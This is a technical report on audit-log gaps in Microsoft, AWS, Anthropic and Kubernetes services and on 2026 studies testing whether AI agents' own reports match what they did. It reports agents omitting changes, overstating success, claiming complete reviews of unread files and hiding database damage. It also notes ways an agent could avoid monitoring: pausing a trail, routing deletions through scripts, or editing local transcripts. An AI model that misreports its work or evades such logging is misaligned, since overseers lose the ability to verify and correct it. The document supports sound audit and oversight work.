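Microsoft had lost audit entries before. From 28 January to 26 March 2022, it failed to generate some entries for emails that people sent from someone else's mailbox or on that person's behalf, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Reveals Audit Gap for Delegate Send Actions* (2022). An agent that handles an employee's email may well send messages this way. Microsoft disclosed the gap on 19 May. The standard licence then kept entries for 90 days, so customers who had it could look back only to 18 February. Their other entries from the first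 three weeks of the gap, which might have helped to reconstruct the missing ones, had expired.

### Two faults in the logs of AI assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions and summarizes documents using a company's files. Microsoft says the standard audit log records Copilot activity automatically once auditing is on. When Copilot uses a file, a new log entry should name that file, but until August 2025 the name was sometimes missing.

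Zack Korman found the fault on 4 July 2025 while testing a product that relied on the log. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he wrote that it could happen by chance and that any organization with Copilot licences probably had an inaccurate log. He had not been looking for the fault, which lends the claim some support, but he gave no figures for how often it happened, so the claim is hard to test.

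The German news site heise wrote in *AI assistant* that Copilot had falsified the logs. That seems too strong, since the entries left out a file's name rather than giving a false one. The omission was still serious, because a company searching the log for a confidential file would have found no sign that Copilot had used it, and the number of Copilot entries could have looked normal.

Korman reported the fault immediately, and Microsoft gave 17 August as the date for a full fix. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a later test in which the entry did name the files. Michael Bargury of Zenity, an AI security company, had described the fault long before Korman's report, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

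Microsoft rated the fault "important", below its top rating of "critical", and did not give it a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws. It first told Korman that customers didn't need to act, and then that only critical flaws in its cloud services qualified for a CVE number. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

Microsoft's first reason makes much less sense for a logging bug than for most other cloud bugs, which stop affecting customers once the provider fixes its software. The fix does not add the missing file names to old entries, and customers who don't know about the fault will keep trusting those entries. Someone investigating a leak from July 2025 could wrongly rule out Copilot.

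Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building and managing agents. Security Labs at the monitoring company Datadog reported in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) that four kinds of administrative change to these agents produced no log entry, although Microsoft documented all four as logged by default. The missing entries were for changes to an agent's sign-in settings, its conversation logging and who could use it, and for the publication of new versions. A reviewer may need these entries to establish how an agent was set up when it made a change.

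Datadog observed the gap from 29 August to 25 September 2025 but does not know when it began. Datadog told Microsoft on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced the fault, rated it important and fixed it by 5 October, and when Datadog next tested, it found all four events in the log. By 13 November, logging of two of them had become unreliable again. Microsoft planned another fix for January 2026, but in March its engineers said they could not reproduce the problem, though Datadog was still seeing it. Datadog's detailed timeline mentions no notice to customers.

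Datadog had also reported a fifth missing event. Microsoft replied that the omission was intended and changed its documentation to match. A reviewer using the old page would have expected an entry that the service did not write, so even the provider's list of events needs testing.

All of these faults were Microsoft's, but this is weak evidence that AWS or Google loses fewer entries. Outsiders found both Copilot faults by testing, and nobody knows how many similar faults elsewhere have gone unnoticed.

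### Late entries and best-effort logs

Log entries may arrive late. Datadog searched Microsoft's log 30 minutes after its test and found entries for only two actions, but it waited 24 hours before concluding that the others were missing.

CloudTrail is usually faster. According to Tracebit, a security company, AWS quoted a delay of 15 minutes until March 2023, when it changed this to an average of about five. Because this is an average, some entries could take much longer. AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* refers customers to a service level agreement, the contract that sets out what AWS promises, but Tracebit says the agreement includes no commitment on this delay.

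Changes to the logging settings also take time to reach all of AWS's systems. CloudTrail follows the old settings until they do, according to AWS's *Managing data consistency in CloudTrail*. A company that switches on data events just before an agent starts could therefore have no log entries for the agent's first deletions. It would be safer to delete a test file in each region the agent will use, and start the agent only once those test deletions appear in the log.

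AWS promises less for S3 server access logs. O'Reilly's *Server Access Logging (Beta)*, an early description, warned that they were not suitable for billing or auditing. AWS still delivers them on a best-effort basis and warns that a record may arrive twice or long after the request. For about an hour after a customer turns the logs on, they may omit some requests.

The two logs compare as follows, using AWS's own comparison and the data event price given earlier.

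| | CloudTrail data events | S3 server access logs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual delivery time | About five minutes | Within a few hours |
| AWS's promise | No guaranteed delivery time | No guarantee of completeness or timeliness |
| Way to detect altered log files | Yes | No |
| Price | $0.10 per 100,000 events, plus storage | Storage only, if delivered to a bucket |
| Deletions by lifecycle rules | No | Yes |
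| Requests with invalid credentials | No | Yes |
| Size of the file | No | Yes |

AWS recommends CloudTrail for logging actions on files, but keeping server access logs as well can help a reviewer. If one of the storage agent's 460 deletions appears in the server access logs but not in CloudTrail, it almost certainly happened, and the reviewer should ask why CloudTrail lacks it. If it appears only in CloudTrail, the server access log record was probably lost in delivery.

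### What CloudTrail's digest files can detect

CloudTrail's digest files show whether anyone has altered or deleted a log file. Each is a signed hourly list of log file hashes, linked to the previous digest in a chain. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, the web console turns digest files on by default for new trails, but users must request them for trails created from the command line.

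AWS provides a command that customers can use to check the chain of digests for a chosen period, from newest to oldest. For each digest, the command confirms that the file is still where CloudTrail put it, verifies the signature and recomputes the hash of every log file the digest lists. If a digest is missing or invalid, the output gives the period that the command could not check.

In AWS's sample output, 63 of 63 log files are valid, but one of the 23 digests is not. The command cannot check the log files listed in that digest, so the 63 presumably don't include them.

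The check cannot detect events that were lost before they reached CloudTrail, or events that the customer never turned on logging for. If a fault caused CloudTrail to receive only 59 of the agent's 60 duplicate deletions, the check would still pass.

CloudTrail writes a digest even after an hour without any activity, with an empty list of log files. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* suggests using these empty digests to show that CloudTrail delivered no log files in that hour, which rules out deletion. But the digest would presumably look the same if a fault had stopped every event from reaching CloudTrail.

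Digest files are better at revealing that someone switched the log off. When logging stops, CloudTrail writes a final digest, and the first digest after a restart doesn't link back to the earlier ones, so an agent that paused the trail would leave a visible break. Breaks can also have innocent causes, such as a mistake in the bucket's permissions that delays delivery, so a reviewer should check the trail's status for delivery errors before accusing anyone.

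### Why a gap looks like a quiet period

AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* notes that events do not appear in any specific order, so a missing event doesn't leave a gap in a sequence the way a missing numbered invoice would. Most alert rules don't help either, because they look for suspicious entries among those that were logged. Microsoft acknowledged that its customers' alerts might not have worked in September 2024, so a security team could have mistaken missing alerts for a calm month.

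Entries can also go missing when a customer copies logs into its own security software. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that if the subscription to one of Microsoft's log feeds lapses, entries for Teams, Power Platform and Copilot silently stop arriving. Microsoft's audit search, however, sometimes displays a message that an error may have affected the results. Jade-T (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, interpreted this message as a sign that some entries might be missing.

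In September 2024, customers could have looked for a drop in the number of log entries, which Mitiga advised even if Microsoft had not contacted them. But only some of Microsoft's log-collecting programs had failed, so many customers may have had a drop no bigger than normal variation. A better check was to compare Entra's sign-in log with sign-in records from another company's software, because those records did not depend on Microsoft's logging.

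The Copilot fault removed only the file name from an entry, so counting entries would not have exposed it. A customer would have had to ask Copilot about a known file and then read the resulting entry. For Copilot Studio, a customer could have changed an agent's settings and checked each change against Microsoft's list, as Datadog did. Sign-in records could show who had used Copilot Studio during the gap, but not what they had changed.

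A company can automate this kind of test by making a harmless change every hour and checking that its entry arrives. If a fault loses a share *p* of entries at random, the chance that at least one of *n* tests goes missing is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 24 tests a day, the company would have a 71 percent chance of noticing a 5 percent loss within a day. For a 1 percent loss, the chance would be 21 percent after one day and 82 percent after a week.

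Real faults are less random than this. The September 2024 bug affected particular servers, and the Copilot fault affected only some requests, so a test that repeats the same action could pass every time while other entries disappear. An agent's ordinary work is more varied. If the agent keeps an accurate list of its actions, the company can check the log for the entry each one should have produced, which could provide hundreds of tests a day. A run of missing entries from the same few hours would point to a fault in the log.

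## 2025 and 2026: what agent platforms record by default

An agent's list of actions can expose gaps in a cloud provider's log, but only if some system keeps that list. Up to four systems can record each action: the model provider, the program that runs the agent, the software that connects it to its tools, and the service it changes. Microsoft records use of its own Copilot by default. Most of the other detailed records are off until a customer turns them on, and several omit common ways of using an agent.

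### One deletion, four records

Suppose the storage agent from the earlier example decides to delete one duplicate report. It uses a model through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. It reaches S3 through the AWS MCP Server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools in that format. The deletion then passes through four stages:

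1. The program that runs the agent sends the conversation so far to the model. The model replies with a request to use a tool, in this case to delete a particular file. Bedrock, as the model provider, can record the conversation and the reply.
2. The program, which developers often call a harness, checks whether the request needs a person's approval. It can record the request, the approval and, later, the result.
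3. The program sends the request to the MCP server, which calls S3. In its sample CloudTrail entry for a tool call, AWS includes an exact copy of the request's parameters, the response and a session identifier.
4. S3 deletes the file and sends CloudTrail a data event with the file's name.

Only the fourth record comes from the system that held the file. The first shows the model's request, which a person may have refused. The program normally sends the result back to the model, so the provider's record may also contain a message that the deletion succeeded, but that message is only the program's report. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* likewise says that transcripts of work on a user's computer show what the user asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to do and what Claude returned, "not what occurred on the device".

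AWS records very little of this by default. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* classes calls to a model as management events, so Event history keeps them for 90 days. The customer has to switch on logging for the text of the conversation, the tool call and the deletion. With only the default settings, the reviewer could see each time the agent called its model, but not which file it deleted.

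The four records don't always match one to one. If the agent writes a short script that deletes all 60 duplicates, the first two records may contain one script, and the fourth may contain 60 deletions. The third contains nothing, because the script calls S3 directly. If the script chooses files by a rule, such as every name ending in "copy", the individual file names may appear only in S3's data events.

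Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a security blog post, argues that the harness is the only layer that touches everything worth recording. This is mostly right for explaining an agent's decision, since the harness handles the instructions and documents the model received and any approval. But the script shows that the claim is wrong for recording the effects of an agent's actions.

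The harness's record also needs protection from the agent. Darinor recommends storing it where the agent's program can add entries but cannot read, change or delete them. Bedrock's conversation log needs protection too, because AWS can deliver it only to storage in the same account and region, where an agent with administrator rights in that account could delete it.

### The defaults

Bedrock does not save prompts and replies unless the customer turns on logging, which must be done separately in each region, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. The log still omits calls made through an endpoint called bedrock-mantle. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* explains that AgentCore, a platform for hosting agents, produces only summary figures by default for its built-in tools and for the gateway that connects agents to other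 tools. These figures can show that a tool is busy or failing, but not which file it deleted.

The table below lists these defaults and those of the other main platforms. The Microsoft rows are from November 2025 and the Anthropic rows mostly from November 2026. The Google row is based on Google Cloud's general rule for Data Access logs.

| Record | Default | Plan or charge | Kept for | Main exclusions |
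|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock: calls to a model | On | Free in Event history | 90 days | Calls to Bedrock's own agents, which are data events |
| AWS Bedrock: prompts and replies | Off | Customer pays for storage | Customer's choice | Calls through bedrock-mantle |
| AWS AgentCore: gateway and tools | Summary figures only | Customer pays for logs | Customer's choice | Individual calls, until the customer sets up logs |
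| Google Cloud agent services: Data Access logs | Off | Storage charge above a free allotment | 30 days | Accounts the customer has exempted |
| Microsoft Copilot and Copilot Studio | On, if auditing is on | Included in the standard tier | 180 days | Other companies' AI apps |
| Other companies' AI apps in Microsoft's log | Off | Pay-as-you-go, by number of records | 180 days | None listed |
| OpenAI: data sent through its API | OpenAI keeps a copy | API | 30 days | Customers with zero-data-retention terms |
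| Anthropic: audit log | On | Enterprise | 180 days in an export | Text of chats; agents' tool calls |
| Anthropic: Cowork and Claude Code transcripts | Off | Enterprise | Six years for sessions on a user's computer; no default period for cloud sessions | Several ways of running Claude Code |
| Anthropic: Cowork telemetry | Off | Team and Enterprise | Customer's choice | Prompts and tool inputs, unless the customer adds them |

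The OpenAI figure comes from Darinor and describes how long OpenAI keeps its copy, which is not a log the customer can search. A company that builds an agent on OpenAI's API should assume it has to keep its own record.

Microsoft's Copilot entries are the most useful of the records that are on by default. Microsoft lists fields for the files, emails and other items that Copilot used and for what it did with each, commonly reading, creating or modifying it. Microsoft's examples don't include deletion, so a company should test whether deletions appear. Because of the faults of 2024 to 2026, it should also test the entries that Microsoft does list.

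According to *Control 3.1*, a guide for financial firms, Copilot records last 180 days even with a premium E5 licence, unless the customer writes a retention policy for them. The guide also gives a fixed period of one year for entries from accounts that don't belong to people, so an agent with its own service account may leave a longer record than one working through an employee's account.

Microsoft says its pay-as-you-go charge applies to tools such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. This charge is more defensible than the one for MailItemsAccessed was, because other companies run these tools and could supply logs themselves. But the entries describe people's interactions with an app, so if ChatGPT changed a customer's record in Salesforce, the reviewer would still need Salesforce's log to confirm the change.

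Microsoft also started logging more of what administrators do to agents. It told customers that it would log actions such as publishing, blocking, updating and deleting Copilot agents by default from October and November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). These entries help establish which agents were available on a given day, but they don't show what each agent did.

AWS's documentation doesn't make clear whether Event history records, by default, the changes agents make through MCP servers that AWS runs. AWS states in a security blog post that when an agent calls a service through one of these servers, the resulting call is a data event. Taken literally, this means that if an agent creates a bucket this way, Event history has no entry for it, although it would have one if a person had created the bucket. The example in the post is a file read, which is always a data event, so it doesn't show whether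 a call that creates a bucket would also be a data event.

AWS's guide to the MCP server says customers can see the server's activity in Event history, but the guide's sample tool call is a data event, which Event history never contains. A company that relies on Event history can have its agent create an empty bucket through the server and check whether an entry appears there.

### Anthropic's records of Cowork and Claude Code

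Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. On a help page archived on 31 March 2026, Anthropic said that its audit logs, Compliance API and data exports did not capture Cowork activity. It told companies that needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work.

The most important part of that exclusion no longer applies. The Compliance API lets a company's compliance staff retrieve records of how employees use Claude. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta version that included both agents. By 25 November 2026, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* no longer labelled their coverage as beta. Compliance staff can now retrieve prompts, replies and tool calls.

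The audit log itself still seems to have the gap. The events that Anthropic lists for it are mostly sign-ins, membership changes and actions on chats and projects, and none covers an agent's tool calls. Data exports may have the gap too, since the same page mentions only chats. Customers on the cheaper Team plan have neither the audit log nor the Compliance API, so for them Cowork's telemetry is the main alternative.

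Enterprise customers also have to turn on the transcripts, and only the organization's Primary Owner can do this. In a course for administrators, Anthropic warns that nobody can later add records for the period before recording starts.

The transcripts don't cover Claude Code sessions that run in Anthropic's own cloud, or those in which the developer signs in with an API key or reaches Claude through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft's cloud. A company could therefore have a transcript of a developer's work one day but not the next, only because the developer signed in differently. The Compliance API also doesn't provide prompts or replies to companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's developer platform.

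Where a transcript exists, it has limits that matter for a change record:

- Anthropic cuts each tool input to 10,000 bytes by default, or about 1 megabyte on request. A long list of deleted files could therefore end early, though a field marks the cut.
- The transcripts never include the model's reasoning or the system prompt, the standing instructions that the program gives the model.
- For sessions on a user's computer, each call to the model expires separately. The beginning of a long session disappears first, and the recorded start time moves forward to the oldest call that remains.

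An old session can thus look complete even after the record of its first hours has expired. A reviewer who looks up a missing session gets the same "not found" response whether the session never existed, has expired, is under zero-data-retention terms or can't be read with the reviewer's key.

Even regular copying can leave gaps, because new calls usually take minutes to become searchable. If each search for recently active sessions looks back only to the time the previous search started, it can permanently miss a session whose last call was not yet searchable at that time. Anthropic recommends overlapping the time ranges by a few minutes and removing duplicates.

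Cowork's telemetry uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending operational data between programs. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that Cowork sends no data until an administrator enters an address to receive it. Each tool call then produces an event with the tool's name, whether it succeeded and whether a person approved it. The approval is valuable because a deleted file's own log wouldn't contain it. But the event omits the file's path unless the company also turns on a setting that captures tool details, and that setting doesn't work for Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone.

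Coding agents may also keep transcripts on the developer's computer. A tool from Archgate can read those of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. These files are useful when nobody has turned on central logging, but an agent that can edit files on the computer may be able to edit them too.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Anyone can write an MCP server. The protocol sets out how a program asks the server what tools it has, sends a call and receives the result, but it doesn't require the server to keep an audit log.

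The Model Context Protocol release of 28 July 2026 deprecated Logging, an optional feature that let a server send log messages to the program that called it. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's changelog, tells developers of new software not to adopt the feature and suggests OpenTelemetry or stderr, the standard channel for a program's error messages. Existing software can keep using Logging for at least 12 months after deprecation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

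Auditors lose little from this because the feature was never an independent record. The server chose which messages to send, and the calling program could discard them. Two other changes in the release could affect a reviewer more.

First, the protocol no longer has sessions. Previously, a server could issue a session identifier for the program to include with every later request, which made it easy to group one agent's calls. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that each request now carries version and capability details and should name the calling software. That name won't distinguish two copies of the same agent. AWS's sample tool call still has a session identifier, but it uses a 2024 version of the protocol.

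As a partial replacement, the new release documents how programs can pass along OpenTelemetry trace identifiers, which let several systems label their records as part of the same task. If the harness and the MCP server both save the identifier, a reviewer can follow the deletion from one to the other. AWS's sample S3 entry has no field for the identifier, so connecting the server's record to the S3 entry still depends on matching the account, file name and time.

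Second, if the connection breaks while the program is waiting for a result, the program has to send the request again with a new identifier. The server may already have carried out the first request, so one intended action can leave two log entries. Repeating a file deletion probably does no harm. But if the tool sends an email, the recipient may get it twice, and an agent that counts only its successful calls would report sending it once.

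Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, credits the release with letting companies control centrally which agents can reach which systems, but argues that the protocol lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. He is right about logging but slightly overstates the problem with tracing. The release documents a tracing convention, although it doesn't help when a server ignores it.

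### Whose name is in the log

An agent using an employee's credentials appears in a service's log as that employee. This is common with coding agents, which take their credentials from the developer's computer. AWS writes that developers often give their own administrator credentials, or even the roles that run live systems, to agents. If a developer and an agent both delete files the same afternoon, a reviewer can't tell from the account name who deleted which.

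AWS now marks requests that come through the MCP servers it runs. The S3 log entry still shows the developer's account, but the invokedBy, network address and calling software fields all contain the MCP server's name. AWS adds the mark itself, so the agent can't fake it. But the mark replaces the network address of the computer that made the request, so a reviewer may need the separate tool-call entry to identify that computer.

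Access rules can use the same information through two settings called aws:ViaAWSMCPService and aws:CalledViaAWSMCP. A company can use them to let a developer delete files but refuse the same request when it comes through the MCP server.

Companies that run their own MCP servers have to add their own mark to identify an agent's changes. The server can attach tags, such as "AI", when it requests temporary credentials. CloudTrail records the tags only in the entry for that request, so the reviewer has to use the session name to find the later deletions. AWS's sample code gives every session the same name. A company that copies the code unchanged could have trouble telling two agents apart, and would do better to put a task number in the name.

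Neither kind of mark appears when an agent uses a command line or runs a script, because the request goes straight to S3 with the developer's credentials. The rule against deleting files through the MCP server doesn't apply to those requests either. It could even make the log less accurate, because an agent blocked by it may try the command line or a script instead, and the deletion would then look like the developer's. AWS recommends limiting the permissions of the underlying role and, where possible, removing general command-line tools from agents that don't need them.

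Most companies would do better to give each agent its own role. The role's name then appears in the log whichever route the agent takes, as long as the agent can't also find the developer's credentials on the same computer. AWS recommends separate roles for agents, with fewer permissions and a tag that identifies them.

Microsoft's Copilot entries have separate fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, alongside the user's identity. Anthropic has cloud sessions that belong to an agent rather than a person, and its *List remote sessions* notes that filtering by user excludes them. An investigator who searches only for the employee who set up an agent could therefore miss the agent's own work.

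AWS and Microsoft do not seem to publish figures on how widely companies use these features. AWS's remark about administrator credentials suggests that many developers have not given their agents separate roles. AWS adds its mark automatically, but the mark appears in data events, so a company that hasn't turned on logging for those events may never see it.

### The Kubo case

Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) describes what can happen when agents share an account. Kubernetes runs software across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubo's team ran an AI agent inside a cluster using K3s, a lightweight version of Kubernetes. Soon afterwards they saw signs that the agent had done something to the cluster's resources and wanted to know whether it had changed a setting by mistake.

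Hexabase, which owns Kubo's website, is describing its own system, and the post promotes its product Captain.AI as a platform for running agents. The post's explanation is still plausible, because both causes it gives follow from how Kubernetes records requests.

The first cause was the audit policy, a set of rules that decides how much the cluster records about each request. Kubernetes has four levels:

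| Level | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Metadata | The account, time, resource and type of action |
| Request | The same, plus the content of the request |
| RequestResponse | The same, plus the content of the reply |

Kubo says many clusters log at something close to the Metadata level to save storage. A log at that level shows that an agent updated a program's settings, but not which setting it changed or the new value. It would identify the deletion of one named resource. Kubo reports finding only an account and a time, which is less than the Metadata level should record, so the team may have simplified its description or had a log with even less detail.

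The second cause was that several agent tasks shared a service account or access token. Their log entries all had the same name, so the team couldn't tell the tasks apart. A more detailed audit policy would have shown what changed, but not necessarily which task changed it.

The repair therefore has two steps. The first is to raise the audit level to RequestResponse, and Kubo points to instructions for this from Rancher, a tool for managing clusters. The second is to give each agent or task its own account. Separate accounts can also reduce how much a company has to log, because Kubernetes can apply different rules to different accounts. The company could record full requests for its agents and only metadata for everything else. It should still exclude requests that contain passwords or keys, since the log would otherwise hold copies of them.

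Kubo also complained that the log didn't show what the agent was trying to achieve. No audit level would fix that, because Kubernetes receives the request and not the conversation that led to it. The team would have needed a record from the model provider or the harness, with a task identifier or precise timestamps to match it to the cluster's log.

As with cloud logs, neither part of the repair could recover the operation that Kubo was investigating.

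## 2026: tests of agents' own records against what the agents did

When a cloud log lacks an entry, the agent's own record may be the only account of the action. Several studies published in 2026 tried to measure how much these records leave out. In the largest, coding agents' final reports mentioned fewer than one in ten of the actions in their session logs. Many of those actions changed nothing, so the figure is weak evidence of how often reports omit changes. The best evidence on that comes from a study of agents working in databases, in which at least 4 percent of the reports that agents wrote after causing damage did not disclose it.

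### Final reports compared with session logs

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. For 5,115 sessions, they compared the agent's final message with the log of tool calls kept by the harness, the program that runs the agent. A language model split each message into separate claims, such as "Created PR #117." The researchers then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, using file names and commands where they could and a language model where they couldn't. Their omission score is the share of actions that no claim matched:

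omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

The mean was 90.6 percent and the median 94.9 percent. Sessions had a median of 59 actions, and reports a median of four claims.

Those two medians nearly determine the result. If each claim can match only one action, four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, so the omission rate can't fall below 93.2 percent, however careful the report is. If an agent edits 12 files one at a time and says so in one sentence, one edit counts as mentioned and 11 as omitted.

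The score also gives every action equal weight, including reading and searching files, which nobody expects to find in a change record. Suppose an agent reads 50 files, edits eight and deletes one. A report that mentions only four of the edits scores 93.2 percent, and so does a report that mentions only three edits and the deletion, although the developer would learn of the deletion only from the second.

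Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not break omission down by type of action, so they cannot separate harmless summarising from omitted changes. Their data might allow it, since they had already sorted the actions into types such as reading, writing and running commands. They also found 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as recursive deletions, which made up 0.3 percent of all actions in the collection. The number of those commands that the reports mentioned would be more useful to a reviewer.

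Another finding is more worrying for change records. When an agent departed from its stated plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. Users most need to hear about these departures. However, the comparison used only the order of action types, and a report with four claims provides little data for that.

### False claims in reports

A report can also include things that didn't happen. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the conversation and tool records that preceded them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37 percent).

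They also studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. Most overstated success. In one session, an agent said its change would make sure that a database's tables existed, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. The agent had edited the code, so a log of file changes would have matched that part of its report, and someone had to run the program to find the problem.

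More capable models have similar faults. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. In 59 to 96 percent of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. These were failures to read files, so they don't show how often the same models omit changes from their records.

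### Final reports compared with the database itself

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents ordinary-sounding jobs with a hidden hazard on nine database systems. For example, one job was to remove everything an application didn't use, but the list of what it did use left out a backup copy of the orders. A program recorded the database's contents, permissions and settings before and after each trial. The researchers treated the difference as the true record of what had changed, so they didn't need a log, and they never counted the agent's account as evidence.

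The agents caused damage in 739 trials. In 123 of these they left no report, mostly because they reached the limit of 15 turns before writing one. In at least 26 of the 616 reports they did write, or 4.2 percent, they missed or denied the change. In total, at least 149 of the damaging trials, or 20.2 percent, had no usable account.

These are minimum figures, because the automatic scorer also passed some misleading reports. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the rates for the models most companies use could be quite different. The missing reports look easier to fix than the misleading ones, since a harness could save a list of the agent's commands even when the agent runs out of turns.

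Comparing the database before and after a trial can't reveal a row that an agent added and then removed, or show who made a change. In one trial with a read-only task, all the objects in the database disappeared, although none of the agent's commands could have deleted them. The researchers think their own software had probably restarted the server with an empty data set.

### A harness that writes false records

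In the SWE-chat studies, the harness wrote the log that the researchers used to check the agent. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness's record is wrong. They modified aider, a coding assistant that saves its conversation with the model in a chat history file. In 14 runs, aider left the model's first reply out of the file. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model had not written, which claimed that the whole test suite had passed.

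The researchers also added a hash chain to aider's record. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had edited the files after aider wrote them.

A second log, which the researchers call the ledger, exposed all 28 falsehoods. A process outside aider's control writes it, using two sources:

- All of the harness's traffic with the model passes through a proxy, which copies every request and reply.
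- A monitor on the computer records each program that starts and each file that changes.

One check looked for each of the ledger's messages in the harness's record and found the 14 missing replies. The reverse check, from the harness's record to the ledger, found the 14 invented paragraphs. Zhao cites this result when distinguishing integrity from completeness.

The 28 runs were an easy test, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they settled the checking rules before making 84 new runs with another company's model. They then altered one passage in copies of 66 records. The checks found 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

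An earlier set of records shows why it mattered to set the rules in advance. The checks found 109 of 115 alterations in that set, but the number of false alarms depended heavily on which harmless differences the rules excused. The checks flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when the rules included only the exceptions named beforehand, and one when the researchers added exceptions after reading the records.

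People and AI models did much worse without the ledger. The best model noticed 49 percent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5 percent of the clean records. Panels of three people noticed 37 percent and wrongly suspected 10 percent.

### Does the outside log reveal missing changes?

The ledger also revealed a fault nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding harness, left 37 of the model's 412 tool calls out of its saved records. It had refused 21 of them because the model sent several calls at once and 14 because they contained an argument it didn't accept. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two. A refused call changes nothing, so a change record could reasonably omit it, but someone investigating what the agent tried to do would want to see it.

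A more important limit is that the check for omissions compares only the messages between the harness and the model. It doesn't use the ledger's entries for programs and files, because the harness's record has no matching entries. If an agent ran a script that deleted 60 files without naming them, the two sets of messages could still agree. The ledger's file entries could contain evidence of the deletions, but someone would have to examine them separately.

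In a separate experiment, the researchers made a harness report a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in the harness's own record, so the false result also entered the ledger's copy of the conversation. The entries for programs revealed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred, because the monitor had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded.

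If the team that operates the agent also controls the ledger, the team could rewrite it, so the ledger isn't a fully independent record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. Those copies can confirm what the harness and model sent each other, but not which files the agent's tools changed.

### Measuring coverage and detail

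Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose separate measures for missing entries and missing details. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

action coverage rate = relevant actions with an entry ÷ all relevant actions

Record fidelity is the share of needed fields that the record contains, averaged over the actions that have an entry:

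record fidelity = sum of (needed fields present ÷ needed fields) for each recorded action ÷ number of recorded actions

The storage agent's task had 863 relevant actions: 400 copies, 460 deletions, and one each for the new bucket, the policy change and the lifecycle rule. With CloudTrail's default settings, only the last three have entries, so coverage is

3 ÷ 863 = 0.35 percent

If those entries contain every field the reviewer needs, record fidelity is 100 percent even though the record is nearly empty, so the figure is misleading on its own.

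Now suppose the company had switched on data events and the agent had deleted the files in bulk before June 2025, when CloudTrail's entries still lacked the file names. Coverage would be 100 percent, because an entry exists for every action, even if hundreds of deletions share one. If the reviewer needs the account, time, bucket and file name for each deletion, and everything is present for the other 403 actions, fidelity is

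(403 × 1 + 460 × 0.75) ÷ 863 = 86.7 percent

Both numbers look good, yet the reviewer can't identify a single deleted file. Fidelity is an average that gives the file name no more weight than the time. To address this, Nian and colleagues also measure the share of an organization's rules that someone can check from the record. Nobody could tell from this log whether the agent had followed a rule against deleting signed contracts, so that rule wouldn't count toward that share.

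Calculating the coverage rate also requires a full list of relevant actions from a source other than the log. Here, the figure of 863 comes from the agent's report. If the agent had also deleted 40 files without reporting them, the true coverage under the default settings would be even lower, but the calculated rate would not reflect this. Nian and colleagues say they have not yet measured any deployed system on all the conditions they set for an audit.

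### Recording actions before they run, or recovering them later

Nian and colleagues also report tests of Aegis, a tool from their own group that intercepts all of an agent's tool calls before they run. Aegis checks each call against the company's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the call's arguments, the decision and the output in a signed hash chain.

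Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of them. Even if the storage agent made a separate call for each of its 863 actions, the median delay would add up to about seven seconds, which is too little to justify not keeping such a record.

Wrongly stopped calls could be a bigger nuisance. Aegis flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls, and at that rate it would flag about ten calls in the storage task. The speed test also doesn't show that Aegis's record is complete. Like a harness's record, it would contain the call that starts a script but not the deletions the script makes.

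When a record is missing, there are far fewer ways to establish what agents did. Nian and colleagues report a method that slightly changes a model's word choices as it writes, leaving a different statistical pattern for each agent. Someone with the right keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. In tests with four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce) to the correct agent.

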